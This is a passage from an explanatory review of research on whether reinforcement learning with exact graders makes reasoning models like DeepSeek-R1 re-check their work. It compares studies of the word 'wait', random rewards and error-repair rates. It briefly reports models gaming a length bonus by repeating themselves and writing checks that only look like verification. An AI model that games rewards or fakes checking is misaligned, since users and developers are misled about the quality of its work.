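DeepSeek-R1, the model most people used, was trained differently from R1-Zero, so its style is not simply a product of the reward. R1-Zero's reasoning was often difficult to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To fix this, DeepSeek first built several thousand example solutions. R1-Zero wrote the first drafts, and the researchers kept those that were readable and had the right answer. Human annotators then rewrote reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model used their versions as examples for rewriting more, and people checked the results. The researchers preferred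 reasoning that began by understanding the problem and then included reflection and verification.

DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on these examples and then ran reinforcement learning, with an additional reward for keeping to one language. The resulting model generated most of a larger set of about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the original base model on this set and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning, which used reward models for general requests.

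R1's developers partly shaped its reflective voice. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek made this change because users find such reasoning more engaging, and they acknowledge that it may lead people to trust the model too much. They attribute R1's vivid reasoning patterns mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

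This matters when people cite studies of R1 as evidence about what rewards do. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that R1 typically re-explores or re-verifies its solution several times before it answers, though often in much the same way each time. Because R1 had seen many examples of verification, this finding can't show what an exact grader does by itself.

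The two sources of the behaviour are not fully separate, because the examples began as R1-Zero's own solutions. The pipeline also gives some evidence that imitation alone was not enough. After DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on the first set of examples, the model solved 59.0% of AIME 2024 problems, below R1-Zero's 77.9%. The next round of reinforcement learning raised this to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. A model can evidently learn the style of careful reasoning without all of the accuracy, although Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples.

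### Similar reports from other models

Other groups soon reported similar behaviour, but they measured it differently, and the results depend heavily on the starting model.

Zhang and colleagues trained Alibaba's open base model Qwen2.5-32B, first on mathematics and then on mathematics and code together. Their reward was also based on rules. They counted responses that contained at least one phrase from a list covering re-checking ("double check", "reexamine"), hesitation ("wait", "but", "maybe") and exploring alternatives ("another way", "hold on"). The number rose gradually, and they conclude that the model developed a self-verification ability. Since a single "but" was enough to count, the figures probably overstate how often the model checked anything. Their examples are more convincing. In some, the model substitutes numbers back into a problem, and in one it writes a program to verify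 an answer it had reached by algebra, though it apparently had no way to run the program.

DeepSeek also trained the same model on code alone, giving 1 point if a program passed every test and 0 if it failed any. Its programming scores improved, but it usually wrote the program straight away, with little reasoning first and little sign of checking. When trained only on mathematics, the model re-examined its steps in mathematics and also reasoned step by step on programming tasks. The code result is a problem for the simplest reply to the skip-checking argument, which is that exact grading is enough to produce re-checking. A likely reason for the difference is that a model can substitute a number back into an equation as it writes but can't run a program in its own text, so the checks available to it find fewer errors in code.

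Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*. They started from models already trained to follow instructions, so theirs was not zero-RL, and they used response length to measure what they called search behaviour. When they rewarded only correct answers, responses became longer for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, but not for the same model on code or for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. When they then based 20% of the reward on a score that rose with length, all the models they tested began to backtrack and verify in at least some of their responses.

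Ye and colleagues used PPO and offer the same explanation as DeepSeek, that the penalty for departing from the reference model builds up with every token and a length bonus cancels it out. If they are right, a small hidden penalty was enough to keep checking from spreading under an accurate grader, as the calculation with c predicts. But longer answers don't necessarily contain more checking, and some of their models learned to get the bonus by repeating themselves.

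Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models with GRPO on about 8,000 mathematics problems each, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and no format score. To avoid relying on keywords or response length, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o read the responses to a set of olympiad problems and label those that contained verification, backtracking, division into subgoals or enumeration of cases. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking went from appearing in almost none of the responses to about half. In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, verification and enumeration became three to four times as common.

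Llama-3.1-8B therefore gained the behaviour in one study but not the other. The studies used different versions of the model, different algorithms and different measures, so the hidden length penalty is only one possible explanation.

A model trained with an exact grader can improve considerably without checking its work more often. Qwen2.5-7B and 32B already showed a good deal of this behaviour before training, and it hardly changed, yet the 32B model's average score across the benchmarks rose from 45.9% to 61.9%. Longer responses don't always mean more reasoning either. Mistral's older 7B model wrote longer responses after training, but much of the text was gibberish in several languages.

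Tang and colleagues report that their trillion-parameter model began to verify its own work without any reward for doing so, and they support this with example transcripts. The model solved 89.1% of AIME 2024 problems after the first stage of training. They had to add a hand-designed reward to guide their 104-billion-parameter model towards structured formatting and self-verification. The graders and settings were otherwise similar, so the difference seems to be due to the model's size or what it had learned before reinforcement learning began.

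Their grader was also not exact throughout. They matched answers by rule at first, but used a language model as judge when the problems became harder and answers could take several valid forms. The judge was given the reference answer, which makes its task much easier than judging a solution unaided, but it could still make mistakes. The developers themselves regarded some of the checking as waste. After the first stage, they removed repetitive verification steps from the model's solutions and retrained the base model on the shortened versions. The retrained model scored higher, at 92.3%.

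The measures can also disagree about a single model. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tested the Mistral-Small-24B model that Zeng and colleagues had trained and found that it almost never wrote "wait" before or after training. So either the model checks its work in other words, or GPT-4o labeled as checks passages that a human reader would not. They also found that "wait" stayed rare in 17 of 18 zero-RL runs that started from base models without the word, though accuracy typically rose by about 43 points.

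## Whether the reward created the checking or amplified it

An exact grader, then, does not automatically make a model write "wait". The reply to the skip-checking argument depends on the claim that the reward caused the re-checking. This could mean that the reward created re-checking in a model that never did it, or that it selected a rare habit of the base model and made it common. DeepSeek's story of an "aha moment" suggests that the reward created re-checking, but most of the later evidence suggests that it selected an existing habit, and that this selection often fails to happen.

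### Creating a behaviour and selecting one

Selection cannot spread a habit that never appears in a model's attempts, as the simulation by Soubki and colleagues illustrated. A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so re-checking is always possible, but if a behaviour rarely appears, the update has little to reinforce.

A rough calculation shows how much the starting rate matters. Suppose attempts with a re-check are right slightly more often, so each update multiplies the odds of re-checking by 1.01. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found reflection in about 0.6% of one small base model's responses. Re-checking would appear in half of all attempts after about 510 updates if it started at that rate, and after about 930 if it started at one attempt in 10,000. After 400 updates, the length of some of the experiments below, it would appear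 in 24% of attempts in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

The figure of 1.01 is invented, and real updates are more complicated, because making a network favour one text also changes how likely it is to write others it never sampled. A model might learn to re-check by combining simpler habits, such as doubting a claim and redoing a sum. Still, a run in which re-checking did not grow may have been too short or started with too little of it.

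### Re-checking before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's base model already re-checked some of its work. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 questions from MATH, using R1-Zero's training prompt template. They counted reflections by comparing keyword matches with a language model's labels, and found a fair number. In one response the model wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another it decided to look for an error and go back over the problem's conditions. Earlier critics had found reflection in the base models that people used to imitate R1-Zero, but not in the one that DeepSeek had trained.

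Liu and colleagues ran R1-Zero on the same questions and found that it reflected more often than the base model, as selection predicts. They also found that reflecting was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

The base model may have picked up the habit from the web. Guo and colleagues say that they pretrained it on web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic text, but that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which it may have learned indirectly. They also say that the mathematics and code it saw included a large volume of reasoning traces. They think this let it produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. So the model had seen worked reasoning it could imitate, even though it skipped fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues do not say how many of the OpenAI answers contained re-checking, so those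 answers could have contributed a lot to the habit or almost nothing.

People also re-check their work in writing. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o list phrases typical of an "aha moment", then searched for similar text in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages that developers often use for pretraining. Many matches came from forum threads in which users try different approaches, spot each other's mistakes and backtrack. Yeo and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly recombines skills from pretraining. They add that the collection contains many forum pages anyway, so the matches are weaker evidence than they look.

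*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) measured how the ability grows during pretraining. It tested 40 publicly released copies of OLMo-2, an open model, saved at different points in training and spanning three sizes. The researchers planted errors in worked solutions to six sets of problems covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, added "Wait," at the end and let the model continue. In 231 of the 240 pairings of a copy with a problem set, the model recovered from at least one planted error. Recoveries became more common as pretraining went on, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the logarithm of the computation used. A 7-billion-parameter copy that had seen only 38 billion tokens wrote that "42.6 is not a whole number" and started again.

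One recovery is a low bar for problem sets of 600 to 9,000 items, so the correlation is better evidence. The researchers also supplied the word "Wait" themselves. They found that models recovered from some errors without it, and more often after more pretraining, but that the word helped a lot. The experiment therefore shows that a base model can re-check when something prompts it to, but is weaker evidence of how often it would do so unprompted.

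The models did worse on their own mistakes. Essential AI tested them only on questions that every copy of a given size had got wrong, so the questions were hard by design. On grade-school word problems, the amount of pretraining correlated strongly with how often a model pointed out a mistake (0.75) but only weakly with how often it reached the right answer (0.26). If that pattern is general, models learn during pretraining to object to their own work before they learn to fix it.

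Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the habit from the skill in a different way. They compared Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, with a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They took solutions by the fine-tuned model, cut each one off just before it wrote "wait", and had the base model continue. It reflected in 18.6% of cases, against 0.6% when it wrote the whole solution itself and almost 100% for the fine-tuned model. A base model tends to continue a text in the style it finds, so part of the increase may come from copying a hesitant tone. But they also found a direction in the models' internal activations associated with reflection. Strengthening it made both models reflect more without further training, so the base model must already have had much of what reflection requires.

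This evidence makes it very unlikely that DeepSeek's reward created re-checking from nothing. It leaves open whether an exact reward reliably selects for re-checking in a model that already does it.

### Where "wait" comes from

In an October 2026 study, Kou and colleagues tracked the word "wait" through the training histories of 120 models. They measured how often it appeared per 1,000 tokens in answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. They treated it as absent below 0.05, or one occurrence in 20,000 tokens.

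The 18 zero-RL runs started from nine base models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" remained almost absent in 17 of them. After one of these runs, a 32-billion-parameter model from the open project Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Other phrases did not take its place. In one of Kou and colleagues' own runs, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" also stayed at zero as sentence openings. The count of 17 in 18 leaves out runs whose published accuracy Kou and colleagues could not come close to reproducing. Including those runs would make it 22 of 23.

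The accuracy gains look more impressive than they are. Liu and colleagues found that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved none of the MATH-500 problems with DeepSeek's template, 50.6% with its own developers' template and 69.0% with no template. Kou and colleagues found that the same model scored 16.9% before training and 76.0% after. Much of that rise could come from the model getting used to the prompt. The result for "wait" does not depend on this, but the accuracy gains do not show that these models learned to reason far better without re-checking.

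Training on example reasoning had a different effect. Developers fine-tuned 14 models on reasoning traces, starting from base models that didn't use the word, and 13 of the resulting models wrote it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The other opened sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. The table compares several routes.

| Starting model | Training | MATH-500 accuracy, before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
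|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Exact reward only | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Exact reward only (the exception) | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Exact reward only, released recipe | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B | Exact reward only, released recipe | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |
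| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, after fine-tuning to write "Wait," | Exact reward only | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

The two rows for Qwen2.5-32B are the most useful comparison. The same base model ended up with about the same accuracy either way, but it only learned to write "wait" when it had examples to copy. (It starts from two different accuracies because the researchers used two different prompts.)

OLMo-3's developers released copies of the model from every stage of training, so it is possible to see when "wait" became common. The word appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens throughout the main part of pretraining. The rate jumped to 4.03 during mid-training, a later stage that uses a smaller, selected dataset, which in this case included reasoning traces. By the end of mid-training, before any reinforcement learning, 88.6% of the occurrences of "wait" already opened a sentence, as they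 do in the outputs of reasoning models.

The exception to the pattern is the General-Reasoner project's run on Qwen3-4B. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens. Most of these were real self-corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues guess that the habit was latent in the base model, because its developers describe a pretraining stage with a larger share of reasoning and synthetic data. The same recipe left the larger Qwen3-14B just under the threshold. In Kou and colleagues' own run from Qwen3-4B, the frequency rose to 0.08 per 1,000 tokens and then fell to 0.03. Still, the General-Reasoner run shows that training with an exact reward can take a word from almost no use to regular use, though the word remains far rarer there than in models trained on traces.

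Later base models may make this kind of test harder to run. All four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested already wrote "wait" about once or twice per 1,000 tokens, and MiMo-7B and SmolLM3-3B wrote it four or five times. Reinforcement learning on such a model is still zero-RL by the usual definition, but it can hardly show that the reward created the habit.

### Opposite effects from exact graders

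The base models for OLMo-3 and MiMo already wrote "wait", and the released training recipes made it more common. In OLMo-3 the rate rose from about 5 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900, and ended at about 12.7. In one solution the trained model wrote the word 36 times, including in "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", where there was nothing to correct.

The increase was also uneven in a way that does not fit useful checking very well. OLMo-3's rate rose from 4.62 to 17.10 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but only from 5.03 to 7.37 on the much harder AIME 2024. Checking should be worth most where the model often makes mistakes, so a reward that selected for useful checks should have had the larger effect on AIME. One possible explanation is that solutions to hard problems contain more working between checks, which would lower the rate per token. But the amount of text that looks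 like checking clearly depended on something other than how much checking the problem needed. When the researchers sampled with less randomness, the trained model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, or about one token in 13, which looks more like a loop than careful checking.

Kou and colleagues then trained the same OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which also rewarded right answers but had no penalty for departing from the reference copy. The rate of "wait" fell to 0.81 times the base model's, whereas the released recipe had raised it to 1.58 times by the same step. When they added a small reference penalty, the result fell between the two outcomes they had defined in advance, and they counted it as undetermined. So over the first 400 steps, two recipes with the same starting model and a similar exact reward changed the rate in opposite directions.

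They also tested what reinforcement learning does to a newly acquired habit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,", and the model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it did not write the word once in 3.1 million tokens. They had predicted that this training would amplify the word.

The limit on response length does not seem to explain the drop in "wait". Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the original limit of 3,072 tokens and earned no reward, so training favoured shorter responses, which have less room for everything. But when Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and looked only at responses that finished, "wait" still fell from 7.45 per 1,000 tokens to less than 0.01, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%.

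This is weak evidence that an exact grader trained checking away, though a defender of the universal skip-checking argument could cite it that way. The researchers could replace "Wait," with "Next," in the example solutions and leave the rest unchanged, which suggests that "Wait," mainly opened sentences and had little to do with checking. A model seeded with "Next," also lost most of its uses of that word, keeping 12%. A word that does nothing for accuracy has D = 0, so even a slight disadvantage should make it rarer, and the experiment may show only that training removed a verbal tic. It does show that a reward for right answers doesn't preserve everything that looks like reflection.

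Other training recipes give similarly mixed results. Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO on about 8,000 mathematics problems, graded by a program that matched the answers. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but the rates of "wait", "recheck", "alternatively" and "retry" hardly changed, even though the base model already used "recheck". They conclude that reinforcing this behaviour requires strict conditions, such as a strong base model. Their model may have been too small, or may have seen too many short solutions in pretraining. Its responses got shorter at first and then longer, but never longer than the base model's. They lengthened while the model was moving closer to its reference copy, so Yeo and colleagues suspect that the penalty for departing from that copy was pulling the responses back to their old length.

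In another experiment, Yeo and colleagues took a Llama model they had already fine-tuned on reasoning traces and changed only how the update spread credit for a right answer over the text before it. With less credit for the early steps, the model switched approaches more often, quickly abandoned anything that did not work at once, and became less accurate. Since the rule for deciding which answers were right had not changed, the extra backtracking was a side effect of a badly chosen setting.

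Results on length are just as sensitive to the recipe. Liu and colleagues note that a common form of GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length. A long wrong answer then gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one, so wrong answers tend to grow. When they removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, the growth stopped. They argue that this bias could partly explain the growth in response length that many people take as a sign of reflection in runs like DeepSeek's. Tang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same division. They left it out at first to encourage long responses, then put it back to stop the length from growing without limit. They kept the division by the standard deviation throughout, which may explain the difference.

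Tang and colleagues also compared four training algorithms on their 104-billion-parameter base model, using the same data and settings. Two of the algorithms, which amplify unlikely words more strongly than GRPO does, lengthened responses much faster but were less stable. Another, which works on whole responses, hardly lengthened them. The researchers measured length and reward but did not count re-checks, though the amount of re-checking seems unlikely to have been the same across all four.

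This matters for the Ring-Zero team's claim that self-verification emerged on its own in the trillion-parameter model. They chose one of the two algorithms that amplify unlikely words because they expected the base model to give step-by-step reasoning a very low probability. Kou and colleagues note that the team does not report how often its base model already wrote the marker. Scale may still matter, as Tang and Yeo both believe, since the 18 zero-RL runs used models of at most 32 billion parameters and DeepSeek's base model is about 20 times larger.

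### Counting a word and counting a behaviour

Kou and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a word rather than the behaviour. Their count would miss a model that redoes a sum without announcing it or that says "let me verify" instead. Zeng and colleagues' Mistral model may be an example. The count can also include uses of the word that aren't reflective. A panel of ten people with PhD-level training judged only 15 of 27 uses of "wait" from the OLMo-3 mid-training stage to be reflective.

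The same panel gives some evidence that the behaviour itself grew in OLMo-3. The annotators labelled 60 sentences from the base model and a late stage of its reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. In the weighted sample, the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. With so few sentences, the second figure is very uncertain (the interval runs from 4.4% to 36.0%), but the direction agrees with the word count. In a separate test with planted errors, "wait" became a better sign that something was wrong, though it also appeared more often when nothing was.

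Language models did less well as annotators. By one model's labels, revisions fell from 26.0% of sentences to 12.9% on the same sample, because it had labelled many ordinary sentences from the base model as revisions. A second model agreed with the human annotators. This is a problem for studies that use a language model to detect re-checking before and after training. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o, which was not tested here, so their figures may be sound, but a model that overcounts reflection in the base model will make the reward look less effective than it was.

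There are other reasons for caution. The histories that Kou and colleagues traced differ in data and recipe as well as in whether the base model used the word, and each released sequence comes from a single training run. All the runs used mathematics in English. DeepSeek-V3-Base was not one of the nine base models, so their result is not direct evidence of what happened in R1-Zero.

### What random rewards can do

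If exact grading is responsible for re-checking, the information in the grades should matter. One way to test this is to reward a model at random, as Shao and colleagues did with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards*. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain it made with correct rewards.

The effect did not carry over to other model families. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest held after Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) reproduced the main result. Random rewards and rewards based on incorrect answers both raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or harmed it. They also did little for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math. The base model's starting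 accuracy probably looked too low because the prompt differed from what the model was used to, as happened in the zero-RL runs above.

Researchers disagree about how random rewards could help. Shao and colleagues' explanation is that the clipping rule in the update strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning in the form of code. Suppose the rule keeps the ratio between new and old probability within 0.8 and 1.2, and the model picks a certain word 90% of the time. An attempt with a positive advantage can never push that word to the upper limit, which would be a probability of 108%. An attempt with a negative advantage can push it down to the lower limit, 72%, where the rule stops any further push. Random rewards can therefore lower the probability only so far but can always raise it, so on average they favour the word. A word that the model picks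 10% of the time can reach both limits and gets no such help.

Gupta and Joshi also report work in which this effect was too small to matter and models outside the Qwen family improved. That work's explanation is that strong models improve more easily. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead proposes that random rewards with clipping mostly change how widely the model spreads its choices among words and teach it nothing about which answers are right.

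The most damaging explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues against contamination by noting that its training datasets are not among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That doesn't address the reconstruction result, which concerns the problems used to measure accuracy.

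*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies the idea more generally, using random rewards to find out what a model can already do. In one experiment, it trained a version of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. Adding an ordinary instruction to solve a mathematics problem sharply changed the model's final accuracy compared with training on the random tokens alone. The rewards and questions were meaningless in both cases, so the instruction must have made the difference. The same pattern appeared with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper proposes that the instruction draws out useful behaviour the model already has, and some of the random updates then reinforce it.

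None of these studies measured whether random rewards make a model re-check more. They do show that an improvement after training with an exact grader is not enough to establish that the grader's accuracy caused it. If random rewards can make a model reason in code more often, they might also make a model that already tends to re-check do so more often. In that case, an increase in re-checking after training with an exact grader would not establish that accurate grading caused it either.

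The clipping effect helps words that a model already tends to choose, so it is a more likely explanation where re-checking was common before training. R1-Zero almost never wrote "wait" in its early output, so clipping is a poor explanation for the rise there. It is more plausible for OLMo-3, which wrote the word about five times per 1,000 tokens before the training began. In some places, such as the start of a sentence after a doubtful result, "wait" may already have been the most likely next word. Nobody has reported the obvious control, which is to run the released OLMo-3 recipe with random rewards and count the re-checks.

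### What the reply needs from the reward

Amplification is enough to answer the universal version of the skip-checking argument, so the reply does not depend on the reward having created the checking. The evidence from base models, which some critics treat as a refutation of DeepSeek's account, therefore corrects a claim about where the behaviour came from but does not affect the incentive argument.

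R1-Zero reflected more than its base model on the same questions, and people judged that OLMo-3 revised its work more after training. If the re-checking is real, both cases count against the universal version of the skip-checking argument, even if the increase came from clipping or some other quirk of the algorithm.

That is not enough to support the reply's claim that accurate grading makes checking increase reward, and that better grading would therefore get agents to check. If checking spread because of clipping or a poorly chosen credit rule, its spread gives no reason to expect that a better grader would spread it further.

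The conflicting results also suggest that exact grading is only one of several conditions that affect re-checking. Re-checking words stayed flat in Yeo's Qwen model, rose or fell slightly in the OLMo-3 base depending on the recipe, and vanished in the model seeded with "Wait," although all of them were rewarded for answers that a program had matched. The calculation with D − c allows for all these outcomes, because the models differ in how well they check, and the length limit, the penalties and the way the update weights long responses all change c.

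The calculation cannot explain everything. Kou and colleagues' two OLMo-3 runs started from the same model, presumably with the same skill at checking, so a difference in benefit cannot explain why the runs differed at the start. Either the recipes penalized checking to different degrees, or they amplified the starting habit to different degrees regardless of how much checking helped. A developer who replaced a weak grader with an exact one might therefore see re-checking increase, decrease or stay the same, and could get any of these results by changing the recipe while keeping the same grader.

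To isolate the effect of the grader's exactness, researchers would need to train the same base model with the same recipe under exact, weak and random graders, and have people label the re-checks in each run. Kou and colleagues come closest with their OLMo-3 comparison, but they varied the recipe and kept the type of grader fixed.

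## Whether the re-checking finds and repairs errors

Re-checking counts against the skip-checking argument only if it finds and repairs errors. If a model writes "wait" ten times as often after training but catches no more errors, training has changed its wording without improving its checking.

Real checking should meet two conditions. The model's next step should depend on whether the draft is wrong, so the detection rate d should be higher than the false-alarm rate f. Removing the check should also lower accuracy, so the gain in correctness, D, should be positive. A model can meet the first condition and fail the second if it detects errors that it can't repair.

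Text that only looks like checking meets neither condition. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Trust, But Verify* from a Qwen2.5-7B model they trained with a reward for right answers. The task was to find the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The model answered 222, wrote "Let's verify", noted that 222 is even and that its digits add up to 6, which is divisible by 3, and then confirmed its answer. Both observations are true, but a multiple of 30 must also end in 0, and the right answer is 2220.

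When a draft answer is right, real and empty checking both end by confirming it. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at what happens to wrong drafts, or alter the reasoning and see what changes.

### Reflection after the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 solutions from each model on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that stated a candidate answer, and a program graded each candidate. Human annotators accepted about 94% of the 426 marked lines they examined. Kang and colleagues defined a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next.

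More than 90% of reflections ended with the answer they started from, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Even a perfect checker would have confirmed most first answers, because most were right. The difference between first-answer and final accuracy is more informative because it measures D directly. Averaged over the five sets, it ranged from 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, while the reflections took up 17–48% of the tokens.

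The table gives some of the results. Its last column is D divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. This is the number of errors the model repaired, minus the number of right answers it made wrong, as a fraction of its original errors.

| Model | Problems | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers repaired, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | MATH-500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% |
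| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Olympiad Bench | 78.4% | 82.6% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | AIME 2024 | 89.6% | 90.0% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | MATH-500 | 93.1% | 96.2% | 45% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | AIME 2024 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 0% |

These models repaired around half or more of their errors on the easier MATH-500 problems, 19–28% on Olympiad Bench and almost none on AIME 2024. This may be because errors on easy problems tend to be slips, which a second look can catch, while errors on AIME more often come from a wrong approach that the model would take again. The MATH-500 figures are probably too high, though, because a solution would look like a repaired error if the extractor mistook an intermediate value for an answer. The extractor was wrong about 6% of the time, and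 the gaps on MATH-500 are only 3–5 points.

R1-0528 stated a candidate answer 6.3 times per solution on MATH-500 but only 3.7 times on AIME 2024. Kang and colleagues take this kind of pattern as a sign that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. The repair figures suggest a more favorable reading, since the model returned to its answer most often on the problems where doing so helped. Short solutions may also just be easier to restate.

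The method counts everything before the first candidate answer as part of the first try. If a model finds and fixes a sign error before giving that answer, the repair adds to first-answer accuracy and not to D. The figures therefore measure only checks made after an answer and understate the total benefit of re-checking.

This also makes it harder to interpret the effect of reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues compared two models, both already trained on example reasoning, before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter one, while the extra gain from later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Either training improved the models' solving without changing their checking, or the models learned to check earlier, before committing to an answer.

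Imitation did not teach repair either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on solutions to about 6,000 problems, varying the share of solutions that contained a real correction from 0% to 100%. In every version, the chance that a right candidate followed a wrong one was about 4% to 6%, compared with 30% (d times r) in the earlier worked example.

### Taking the re-checking away

Kang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it had given its first answer. Its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and it used 30% fewer tokens. The re-checking therefore meets the second condition in this model, although it adds only about four points of accuracy. The true gain may be slightly smaller, since the stopping points came from a small detector model that could have cut off some solutions too soon.

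Another approach is to suppress the words that go with re-checking. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) made it almost impossible for models to produce "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "check", "verify" and a dozen other words. They tested QwQ-32B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and Qwen3-32B five times each on three sets of contest problems. Solutions became 13–31% shorter, and changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2–3 points to a gain of 6.

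This test is only weak evidence that the re-checking was useless. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a difference of two points is three answers out of 150. Wang and colleagues also marked a solution wrong if it ran past 32,768 tokens, so shorter solutions could have raised accuracy by finishing in time. And a model can still check its work without using the banned words. In one solution that Wang and colleagues describe, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false root and tested its result in both original equations. With the words available, it had worked through essentially the same algebra five times. The ban seems to have removed the repetition in this case and kept the useful check.

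The ban did more damage to three smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned by imitating a stronger model. They lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues conclude that imitation makes a model's reasoning depend on these words in a way that reinforcement learning does not. However, Kou and colleagues list both QwQ-32B and the Qwen3 models among those that learned from reasoning traces, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the two training methods. The ban also shortened a small vision model's answers on one set of image problems by 60% but lowered its accuracy by 7 points, so some of the removed text was useful.

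*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about these words and adds some evidence that models overuse them. Responses contained 106 such words on average, and 96% had more than one "wait". In the 100 responses with the most, the model gave "wait" an average probability of 0.88 where it appeared. A probability that high suggests habit, although a model that had just detected an error might also be nearly certain to write "wait".

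### Whether the answer depends on the text

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured how much each step of a solution affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, asked the model for its answer immediately, and recorded how far its confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The step's score is the average size of the two movements:

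score = ½(|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

A step counts as decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that it moves the model's confidence by no more than half a percentage point. On MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Accuracy stayed mostly the same when the lowest-scoring half of the steps was removed and the model was prompted again with the rest.

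A useful check can still get a low score, because confirming a right answer has little effect when the model's confidence in it is already high. The second part of the score partly addresses this, since a good check should bring the model back to the right answer when the earlier numbers are wrong. Zhao and colleagues show one case in which a check did this and another in which the model wrote a correct verification and then didn't use it, but they don't say how often each happens. Most of the decorative steps were ordinary intermediate calculations, so the study gives no reason to think that checks are decorative more often than other steps.

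They also found a direction in the model's internal activations that separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. Shifting the activations in that direction could make a model use a verification step it had been ignoring and correct its earlier error. In such cases, the check had produced the right information, but the model had not acted on it.

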